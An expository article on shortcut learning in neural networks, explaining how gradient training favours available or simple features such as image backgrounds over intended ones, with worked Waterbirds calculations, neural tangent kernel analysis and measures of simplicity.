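# How gradient-based training selects features, and when they differ from the features that matter

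## What features are and how training can pick the wrong ones

In machine learning, a feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as the shape of a bird in a photograph or the colour of the background. Features often occur together, as when cows stand on grass, ducks float on water, or patients with a given disease cluster in certain hospitals. A model trained on such data can often get the right answer from any of several features. The designers usually care which one it uses, because those features can give different answers on new data.

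A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many failures of this type in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and gave them their common name, shortcut learning. Animals also learn shortcuts. The paper describes laboratory rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour, but experimenters found that they were using the smell of the paint.

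### Networks, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces a score f(x). With two classes, the sign of the score gives the answer, for instance positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird".

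The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels, the answers recorded in the training data. With labels y = +1 or −1, a common choice is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves to the wrong side. A gradient step computes, for each weight, how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

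A network with two weights is enough to show what a gradient step responds to. Let the score be w₁·(shape) + w₂·(background), where the label and both features are +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let both weights start at zero. The first step raises each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. If the shape always agrees with the label, its average is 1. If the background agrees in 95% of the images, its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. So the weight on the background rises nine-tenths as much as the weight on the shape, and nothing in the calculation identifies the shape as the feature the designers intended. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) builds its framework on this fact. It defines a feature as any function from the input to a number, and calls a feature useful if it correlates with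 the label. A classifier that minimises its loss will use any useful feature, whether or not it means anything to a human.

A network represents a feature when an observer can recover the feature's value from the numbers in its inner layers. It relies on a feature when its outputs depend on that feature. To check whether a bird classifier relies on the background, one can paste the bird onto different scenery and see whether the answer changes. The answer may stay the same even if the network represents the scenery in detail.

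The intended target is what the designers want the model to respond to or pursue, whether or not the training signal captures it. A core feature determines the intended target both in training and afterwards. A shortcut feature predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Many papers say "spurious feature" instead, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two terms as largely synonymous. A proxy is anything that correlates with the intended target in training but may not do so elsewhere. Proxies include shortcut features and, for example, a goal that an agent acquires in place of the intended one.

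*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which exist in the data, from shortcuts, which arise only when a model bases its decisions on those correlations. A spurious correlation makes a shortcut possible but does not explain why training produces one.

### The waterbird example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that makes it easy to measure how much a model relies on the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

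Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the background points to the wrong label. These two groups make up 5% of the training set, or about 240 of 4,795 images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

A classifier that uses only the background gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, so its average accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. A classifier that uses only the bird and misclassifies one bird in twenty, whatever the background, also averages 95%. But worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% for the background classifier and 95% for the bird classifier.

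The difference begins to reduce accuracy under distribution shift, when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. If the minority share in the new data is m, the background classifier's accuracy is 1 − m. It scores 50% when every bird is equally likely to appear on either background, and 5% when the pairing reverses. The classifier that uses the bird stays at 95% throughout.

Real networks fall between these two. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to minimise average loss, and varied how closely they let it fit the training images.

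| Classifier | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (calculated) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained until it fits every image | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Network with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Network stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

The network that trained to the end scores above 95% on average, so it must use some information from the bird. It classifies every training image in its worst group correctly but misclassifies 40% of the test images in that group, so what it learned about those few training birds generalized only in part. The network that stopped early performs much like a classifier that uses only the scenery, though few people would have found its average score alarming.

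### What counts as a shortcut

Researchers disagree more about how to define a shortcut than about whether the waterbird background is one. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and does well on fresh test data from the same source, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule still works. Applying this definition requires only a suitable test set. However, whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which change in the data one tests and on what the designers intended, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder".

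Another approach uses the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious by this definition. But it is also stable, so a model could keep using it for prediction without failing under an ordinary distribution shift.

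Defining shortcuts by the lack of a causal link is also difficult. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, consider a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. A rule that admits only causes of the label would exclude lung opacity, the sign a physician would use, because the infection causes the opacity and not the reverse. If the rule instead admitted anything causally connected to the label, it would include the hospital's watermark on the scan, since infection affects which hospital admits the patient. Bellamy and colleagues therefore ask whether the causal paths between the feature and the target persist from the training hospitals to the ones where the model will be used. On their account, a shortcut may even cause the target in training, as long as that effect disappears in deployment. This is in effect a definition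 by shift, with a causal explanation added. To apply it, designers need outside knowledge, because they cannot tell from the training data alone which paths will persist.

Fragility and failure under shift are evidently different properties, though some researchers connect shortcuts with fragility. Ilyas and colleagues describe features that predict the label well on ordinary test images, but whose correlation with it an adversarial perturbation (a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input) can reverse. The waterbird background withstands tiny changes but fails when the scenery changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) used five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, to test twenty networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks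 did. Training against fragility can therefore make failure under shift worse.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define spurious features using conditional dependence. A feature is spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in deployment. Their experiment uses numerical descriptors of an optimisation problem to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale while keeping the order does not change which one does better, but it alters many of the descriptors. A model given all the descriptors reached an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model given only the unaffected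 descriptors reached 0.45 on both. Since the right answers did not change, the first model's drop can only come from its use of information that the algorithms ignore.

Whether the background in Waterbirds counts as spurious depends on which of these definitions is used. The labels follow the species exactly, so anyone who knows the species learns nothing more about the label from the background, in training or later. The background is therefore not spurious by conditional dependence or by fragility. It is a shortcut under the definitions based on failure under shift and on whether a feature causes the label. The result for conditional dependence also depends on the choice of core feature. If the core feature is what a blurred photograph shows of the bird, rather than the species itself, the background does add information and so counts as spurious. Conditional dependence picks out features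 that an ideal statistician would want to use on the training data, but the Waterbirds background is a problem because a network uses it when it doesn't need to.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes a formula for deciding whether one feature, α, is a shortcut relative to another, β. Each pair of inputs that differs in α and agrees in β scores 1 if the classifier gives both inputs the same answer and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same. S(α) is the average score over these pairs, and S(β) is the same average over pairs that differ in β and agree in α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S(α) < S(β), and the shortcut bias is half the difference.

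For the classifier that uses only the background, let α be the background and β the type of bird. Two waterbirds on different backgrounds get different answers although their labels match, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. A waterbird and a landbird on the same background get the same answer although their labels differ, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the largest possible value. For a classifier that labels every bird correctly, both averages are zero, so the bias is zero.

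Li and colleagues also prove that whenever a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. Under their definition, saying that a model has a shortcut therefore means only that it makes mistakes. The proof uses the classifier's own output as the shortcut feature. Pairs with the same label and different outputs give −1, pairs with different labels and the same output give 1 (the printed proof has 0 here, which does not affect the conclusion), and the inequality follows.

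The definition is broader than the theorem suggests. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of birds correctly, with errors that fall at random, and every photograph has the result of a coin toss stamped in the corner. Two birds of the same type get different answers with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and two birds of different types get the same answer with the same probability. The coin toss therefore counts as a shortcut with a bias of 0.095, although the classifier never used it. This makes the formula too broad to be an informative test of whether a shortcut exists. Li and colleagues start from two informal conditions, that a shortcut is easy to learn and that it misleads, but the formula captures only the second. It works better for measuring bias between two features named in advance, provided the result is compared with the score of an irrelevant feature like the coin toss.

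Failure under shift remains the most workable criterion of the lot, because an experiment can decide it once the shift has a name.

### Three cases

A model can learn an unintended feature for different reasons, which can require different fixes.

Sometimes the training signal cannot separate two features. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right, so position fitted the labels just as well as shape did. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Training on images that broke the pattern would have helped, but adding more images of the same kind would not. A different architecture might also have helped, because a convolutional network applies the same detectors all over the image and so could not have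 used position in this way.

In other cases the intended feature predicts the training labels better, but the network learns to rely on another. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the species matches every label and the background matches only 95% of them. Hermann and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. One feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and another 85%, but the less predictive feature was 64 times larger in scale in the input. Their networks relied on this larger feature more than the statistically best classifier would. In these cases the data already contain evidence against the shortcut, so the explanation has to come from how networks learn.

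Finally, the training signal itself can make the wrong feature useful for prediction. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past human decisions to find strong candidates from their résumés. Gender predicted those decisions so well that the model inferred it from other details, such as the name of an all-women college, even when applicants' names were removed. The labels recorded whom earlier recruiters had chosen, which is only a proxy for who would do the job well, so a model that fitted the labels more closely would also have reproduced the recruiters' bias more closely.

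## Availability and why a less predictive feature can win

Predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, cannot by itself explain why networks rely on the scenery in Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues proposed that availability also matters. Availability is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. They used artificial data in which they could vary the two independently.

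### A dataset with two adjustable features

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean μ·y and variance 1. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which its number has the same sign as the label. The core feature has μ = 1.28, which gives a predictivity of 0.9. A shortcut with μ = 1.04 has a predictivity of 0.85. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

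The network receives neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·z_s·u_s + α_c·z_c·u_c,

where u_s and u_c are fixed random directions and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Every input therefore carries both features, and raising α_s makes the shortcut larger without making it any more informative. A classifier can cancel an amplification of 64 by dividing the matching weight by 64, so the best possible classifier makes the same decisions whatever the amplification.

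The best classifier uses the shortcut as well as the core feature, because combining two noisy features gives better predictions than using one. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, the optimal weight on the shortcut is about 0.4 times the weight on the core feature. Because some use of the shortcut is optimal, Hermann and colleagues compared each network with an optimal classifier found by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method that is exact for data of this form. They measured the reliance of both on the shortcut using 900 probe points spread evenly over the values of z_s and z_c. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

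### What raises the bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero) and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53.

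The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, with the shortcut amplified 64 times and its predictivity at 0.85. Linear networks, which amount to a single weighted sum of the inputs at any depth, showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) was enough to produce it. In a separate experiment, networks relied more on a feature in plain form than on one obscured by several nonlinear transformations, a difference closer to what other researchers call simplicity.

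To test this on images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut set the colour of the circle, and the core feature set the colour of the square. They varied availability by making the circle between one and five times the area of the square, and trained ResNet-18 on the images. When both colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive. A large object affects more pixels, so it acts much like an amplified feature. Backgrounds may have the same advantage in images of birds, since they are usually larger than the birds.

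The same group then altered Waterbirds photographs. As the background became more predictive in training, ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on birds in the wrong scenery than an optimal classifier would have. It recovered some of that accuracy when the experimenters enlarged the birds, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. The photographs do not separate predictivity from availability as cleanly as the artificial data does. Removing colour may make a lake harder to tell from a forest, which would reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability.

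### The neural tangent kernel

Amplifying a feature adds no information, but it changes how fast gradient training reduces different parts of the error. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how a training step on one example changes the output on another.

Let f(x) be the network's score for input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. A small gradient step on an example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′). The score on a different example x then changes in proportion to

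K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This is the kernel, K(x, x′). Fitting x′ changes the score on x a lot when the kernel is large and not at all when it is zero. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the derivatives with respect to w are the inputs, so K(x, x′) = x·x′.

We can derive the speed of learning by assuming a squared loss, ½ Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)² over the training examples, and gradient steps small enough to treat training as continuous, with learning rate η.

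1. The weights move downhill at the rate η Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j)) ∇f(x_j).
2. By the chain rule, the score on example i changes at the rate ∇f(x_i) times that motion, which is η Σ_j K(x_i, x_j)(y_j − f(x_j)).
3. Write e for the list of errors y_j − f(x_j). The labels do not change, so de/dt = −ηKe, where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples.
4. An eigenvector v of K is a pattern of values over the examples that K only rescales: Kv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Let c = v·e be the amount of that pattern in the error. Multiplying step 3 by v gives dc/dt = −ηλc.
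5. If K stays fixed during training, the solution is c(t) = c(0)·exp(−ηλt).

So each pattern in the error decays exponentially, at a rate set by its own eigenvalue. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 10 and 1. When the first has fallen to exp(−5) of its starting value, or under 1%, the second is still at exp(−0.5), or about 61%. The second needs ten times as long to reach the same point. With unlimited data, the patterns become functions of the input called eigenfunctions, which Lim and colleagues define as the network's features.

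Step 5 requires a fixed kernel K. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that K barely changes, and in the limit of infinite width, K does not change at all.

In a linear model, a feature with amplification α adds α²·z·z′ to the kernel. If two features are uncorrelated in the data and otherwise alike, amplifying one by a factor of 64 multiplies its eigenvalue by 64², or 4,096, so the model learns it 4,096 times as fast as the other.

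### Why common combinations are learned first

A feature can have a large eigenvalue because it is amplified or because it appears in many examples, and Lim and colleagues studied the second case. They assume that the data fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land, and that a linear network learns to label them. Cluster k has weight π_k, the fraction of examples it contains, and its examples scatter around the cluster's mean with variance σ² in every direction.

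The results are simplest when the cluster means have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. There is then one eigenfunction for each cluster, the projection of the input onto the cluster's mean. Its eigenvalue is σ² + π_k, and its weight in the fully trained network has the size

w_k = π_k / (σ² + π_k).

The numerator is how strongly the projection correlates with the label, and only the examples in cluster k contribute to it. The denominator is the projection's average square, and every cluster adds some scatter to it. A small cluster contributes less to the numerator while the scatter in the denominator stays the same, so the best-fitting function gives that cluster a smaller weight.

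| Within-cluster variance | Cluster weight | Eigenvalue | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.451 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.980 |

With the larger variance, the network learns the large cluster almost four times as fast as the small one and ends up giving it two and a half times the weight. With the smaller variance, the difference in speed is greater, but the final weights are nearly equal. Given two large and two small clusters of these sizes and a variance of 0.1, the trained network would misclassify about 2% of new examples from the large clusters and about 20% from the small ones.

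Clusters at right angles share no features, which is unrealistic for Waterbirds, where a waterbird on land shares its bird type with one cluster and its background with another. The general form of the result covers this case. Suppose the input is two numbers, one for the background and one for the bird, each ±1 plus scatter of variance 0.1. The label follows the bird, both labels are equally common, and the minority share is 5%. One eigenfunction is then the sum of the two numbers, with eigenvalue 2.0, and the other is their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. The network quickly learns to predict the label from the sum, but learns ten times more slowly which number to use when their signs differ.

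After the first step, the background's weight is 0.9 times the bird's, as in the two-weight network of the previous section. The ratio is still 0.65 (0.37 against 0.57) when the error in the sum of the two weights has fallen below 1%, and it is 0.31 (0.225 against 0.725) at the end of training. The bird has the larger weight throughout, so the imbalance between groups does not produce a pure background classifier here. Amplifying the background can produce one, at least for a while. If the background and its scatter are both doubled in scale, the background contributes 2² × 0.9 = 3.6 times as much to the score as the bird after the first step, and the network gets most minority examples wrong.

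Lim and colleagues also checked their account on nonlinear networks. In a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background. In a classifier for blonde hair, they responded to the edges of the face or the background, not to the hair. For ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues measured the availability of a labelling by how far it lies along the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel. On average, the true labels were less available than a "shortcut label" that counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds.

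The ResNet result is weaker than it sounds. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label after looking at the network's predictions, and those predictions matched the shortcut label on about 83% of the test images and the true label on 82%. After 1,000 steps, the difference in availability on Waterbirds was 0.018 under the squared loss, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs. Under the more usual cross-entropy loss, it was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045, so that average is very weak evidence of a difference.

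### Linear models, biased or not

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are nearly unbiased, whereas Lim and colleagues derived a preference for shortcuts in linear models. The results are compatible because the two groups varied different things and used different baselines.

Hermann and colleagues change the scale of a feature and measure a network's bias as its departure from the optimal classifier, here linear discriminant analysis (LDA). For two classes of equal size, fitting a linear function to the labels by least squares gives the same decision boundary as LDA. A linear network trained long enough on the squared loss therefore converges to the optimal classifier, so its bias must be close to zero. Amplifying a feature changes how fast the network converges but not which classifier it reaches.

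Lim and colleagues vary how many examples each cluster has, which changes the final weights. They point out that these weights belong to the "optimal" function for the training distribution. In the Waterbirds calculation above, the best linear function puts a weight of 0.225 on the background, because the bird's number is noisy and the background helps to correct it. Lim and colleagues would call this a lasting influence of the shortcut, but by Hermann and colleagues' measure the same function has a bias of exactly zero. A classifier that is statistically optimal on its training data can still lose accuracy when the backgrounds change, so a low shortcut bias by this measure does not guarantee robustness to distribution shift.

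Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that linear networks are unbiased, but it relies on a different reason from their experiments. The proof assumes almost no variance within each class, so each class shrinks to a point and the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature then changes the learned function's size but not its shape. Their test measures sensitivity by shape, so the measured sensitivity is zero for any amplification. Yet the function weights each hidden number z by α²μ. If both features are equally predictive and the shortcut is amplified 64 times, the shortcut gets 4,096 times the weight of the core feature, which would count as a nearly complete bias on the grid of probe points. The linear networks in the experiments did not show this bias because their data varied within each class, which gave them examples where the two features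 disagreed. Lim and colleagues object to the small-variance assumption too, because it also removes the effect of cluster size on the final weights.

The companion proof for ReLU networks is more informative because the approximated kernel has two eigenfunctions, so the shape can change. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ ≈ 1.04) overtakes a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 (μ ≈ 1.28) once its amplification α exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. However, the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small changes of scale. The theorem predicts which feature has the advantage but does not explain biases as large as 0.53.

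Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a better clue to why nonlinearity matters. They measure spurious correlation by replacing the core part of an input and checking whether the output still correlates with the original label. For instance, a truck might replace a boat against the same blue background. In their data, the label depends only on the core feature, plus label noise. Ordinary linear regression then learns no spurious correlation on average, but ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, does. Under their assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where increasing it also increases spurious correlation.

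The algebra is the same as in the cluster model, except that a ridge penalty adds the constant to each eigenvalue in the denominator, in place of the within-cluster variance σ². In the Waterbirds calculation, replacing all the scatter with a ridge penalty of 0.1 gives the same final weights of 0.225 and 0.725. But unlike scatter that grows with the feature, a ridge penalty makes the learned weights favor features with a larger scale. A feature amplified 64 times needs only 1/64 of the weight to have the same effect on the output, so its penalty is 1/4,096 as large.

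Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a wide nonlinear model behaves like ridge regression even without an added penalty. Their model has a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. The strength of the built-in penalty depends on how nonlinear the hidden units are. In their simulation, the penalty was about 0.05 with tanh units, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. With nearly linear units it was about 0.005, and the spurious correlation almost vanished. This could explain why Hermann and colleagues saw a bias appear as soon as they added a nonlinear hidden layer, but the result concerns networks whose hidden layer is never trained, and neither group tested the explanation on the two-feature data.

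### What a fixed kernel leaves out

Networks that train with a nearly fixed kernel are in the lazy regime. Their hidden layers barely change, and training only adjusts how the output combines them. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that a lazy network trained to judge whether two symbols are the same could not form a representation of sameness. It relied instead on statistical associations that took a great deal of training data to learn. *Get rich quick* (2024) analyses the opposite, rich regime, in which the kernel changes as the network learns, and progress can stall and then suddenly speed up instead of slowing gradually.

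With a fixed kernel, the patterns in the error also decay independently, each at its own rate. This independence may not hold in networks that learn their hidden features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on a combination of inputs but not on any single input, and finds that the spurious feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it.

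Even where the kernel is a good guide, its eigenvalues depend on the network's starting weights as well as the data. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in images where 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. Starting from random weights, the shortcut label (dark or light) was more available than the true label (cat or dog), and the network relied on it more. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, both results reversed. A feature's availability therefore depends on the particular network, and partly reflects what that network can already pick out before training on the task begins.

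The kernel measure can also rank features wrongly. In another test, Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained from random weights. The test predictions ended up closer to the background label than to the true one, even though the background label had lower availability. The network had first learned to call every image a landbird, because most of them are, and this rule was closer to the true labels than to the background. The effect of this early shortcut on the measure hid the background shortcut, which the network learned later.

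Architecture also changes the balance between availability and predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with ordinary multilayer networks. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of ones in that half was odd or even. Adding bits makes the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. The transformers handled low predictivity better and low availability worse than the multilayer networks did. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the difference may not come from architecture alone.

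Paren also trained both types of network on data with five weak features of predictivity 0.6 and one perfectly predictive feature. With 8,000 examples, both types fitted the training data almost completely. But when the weak features had four or six bits each and the perfect feature had ten or more, both types had trouble using the perfect feature. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the multilayer networks, but the transformers often did worse. In a simpler test with two features, an 8-bit feature of predictivity 0.85 and another of 6 to 12 bits, both types learned to use the better feature in every combination once they had 80,000 examples, though the transformers also needed more training steps.

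## What makes a feature simple, and when simplicity helps

Many researchers explain shortcuts by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. On this account, a network relies on the background because a lake is simpler to recognise than a waterbird. The same tendency may explain why networks learn anything useful from limited data. Both claims depend on what counts as simple, and researchers measure simplicity in several ways.

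### Measures of simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by counting the linear pieces of a decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. The complexity is the fewest pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If positive examples lie above zero on some coordinate and negative examples lie below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in k bands along the coordinate, called k slabs, the classifier needs k − 1 pieces.

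Frequency measures how rapidly a function's output varies as its input changes. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of sine waves, and in a simple function the low-frequency waves dominate. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

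Degree applies to functions of bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product with a nonzero weight. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a majority vote among three voters, which equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) and so has degree 3. The parity of d bits is the product x₁x₂…x_d, which has degree d, the highest possible.

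Description length is the number of bits needed to write the function down in some fixed code. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function in a fixed programming language. No algorithm can find this length for every function, so researchers use substitutes, such as the compressed size of a list of the function's outputs. Few functions have short descriptions, since at most 2^k functions can have a description of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026).

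### Where the measures disagree

Degree and description length can rank two functions in opposite orders. The parity of 100 bits has degree 100, but a one-line program computes it. A weighted sum of the same bits, where each weight is an arbitrary 16-bit number, has degree 1 but takes about 1,600 bits to describe.

The number of pieces and frequency can also rank features differently. A label that is positive only in a band covering a thousandth of a coordinate's range needs just two pieces, but it contains frequencies up to about 1,000. Five equally wide slabs need four pieces, but most of their variation has a frequency of two or three.

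These differences matter because they lead to different predictions about new inputs. Abbe and colleagues consider a network that learns the majority vote from data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. Many functions fit such data. The one with the least weight on high-degree products is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which has degree 2. Its sign follows a plain rule: yes if the first two voters both say yes, and otherwise whatever the third voter says. When the first two vote no and the third votes yes, the function gives +1, but the majority is −1. A person would probably call "go with the majority" the simpler rule. Abbe and colleagues prove that several simplified types of network converge to the lowest-degree solution, and found that transformers tend towards it in experiments. Here a bias towards low degree gives the wrong answer on the missing cases.

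The frequency ranking also depends on how the data are arranged in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed data points along a flower-shaped closed curve and trained networks to reproduce a signal that oscillated along it. Networks learned fast oscillations more easily when the flower had more petals. A curve with many petals moves back and forth across the plane many times, so a function that varies slowly over the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

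The measures agree better on more typical functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated networks with random weights on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and found that frequency, compressibility and the order of a polynomial approximation were closely correlated. The clear disagreements come from functions like parity, which ordinary networks with random weights seldom compute.

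In large trained models, however, the choice of measure can decide whether an experiment finds any difference. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made the units of a ResNet-50 image encoder progressively smoother, which should favour simpler functions. An earlier measure, based on how much the output changes along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse detail to its sensitivity to fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42. This ratio concerns frequencies within the image, not the frequencies of the function that classifies it. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the function itself. Changes that improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, tend to raise the function's frequency overall but lower it near examples of each class, a pattern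 that one number for the whole function would hide.

### Slabs and paired images

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew the complexity of every feature. In one, each example has 50 coordinates. The first is linear, the other 49 are 5-slabs, and any one of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no input number corresponds to a single feature.

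To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they replaced the feature's values with values drawn independently of the label and checked how well the network's scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the result to 0.5, while randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a fully connected network ignored the slabs even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn slabs, because without the linear coordinate they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples.

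Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, one coordinate is −1 or +1 according to the label. Another is a 3-slab, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. After a few gradient steps, the network classifies almost perfectly using the linear coordinate, while its weights on the slab coordinate have barely moved. The two-weight network from the start of this account suggests why, since its first step depends on the average of the label times the feature. This average is 1 for the linear coordinate but 0 for the slab coordinate if −1 and +1 are equally common, even though the slab coordinate also determines the label.

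When all features predict equally well, using the slabs instead of the simple feature doesn't improve accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature less predictive. They placed 10% of the examples in a narrow zone around zero on the linear coordinate, where it doesn't predict the label, which lowered its predictivity to 95%. The other coordinates were 7-slabs with a predictivity of 100%. Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% when the linear coordinate was randomised. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks must have memorised many of the ambiguous training examples without learning the slabs, which would have classified those examples correctly.

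In a test with images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and randomising the photograph had no effect on their outputs. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

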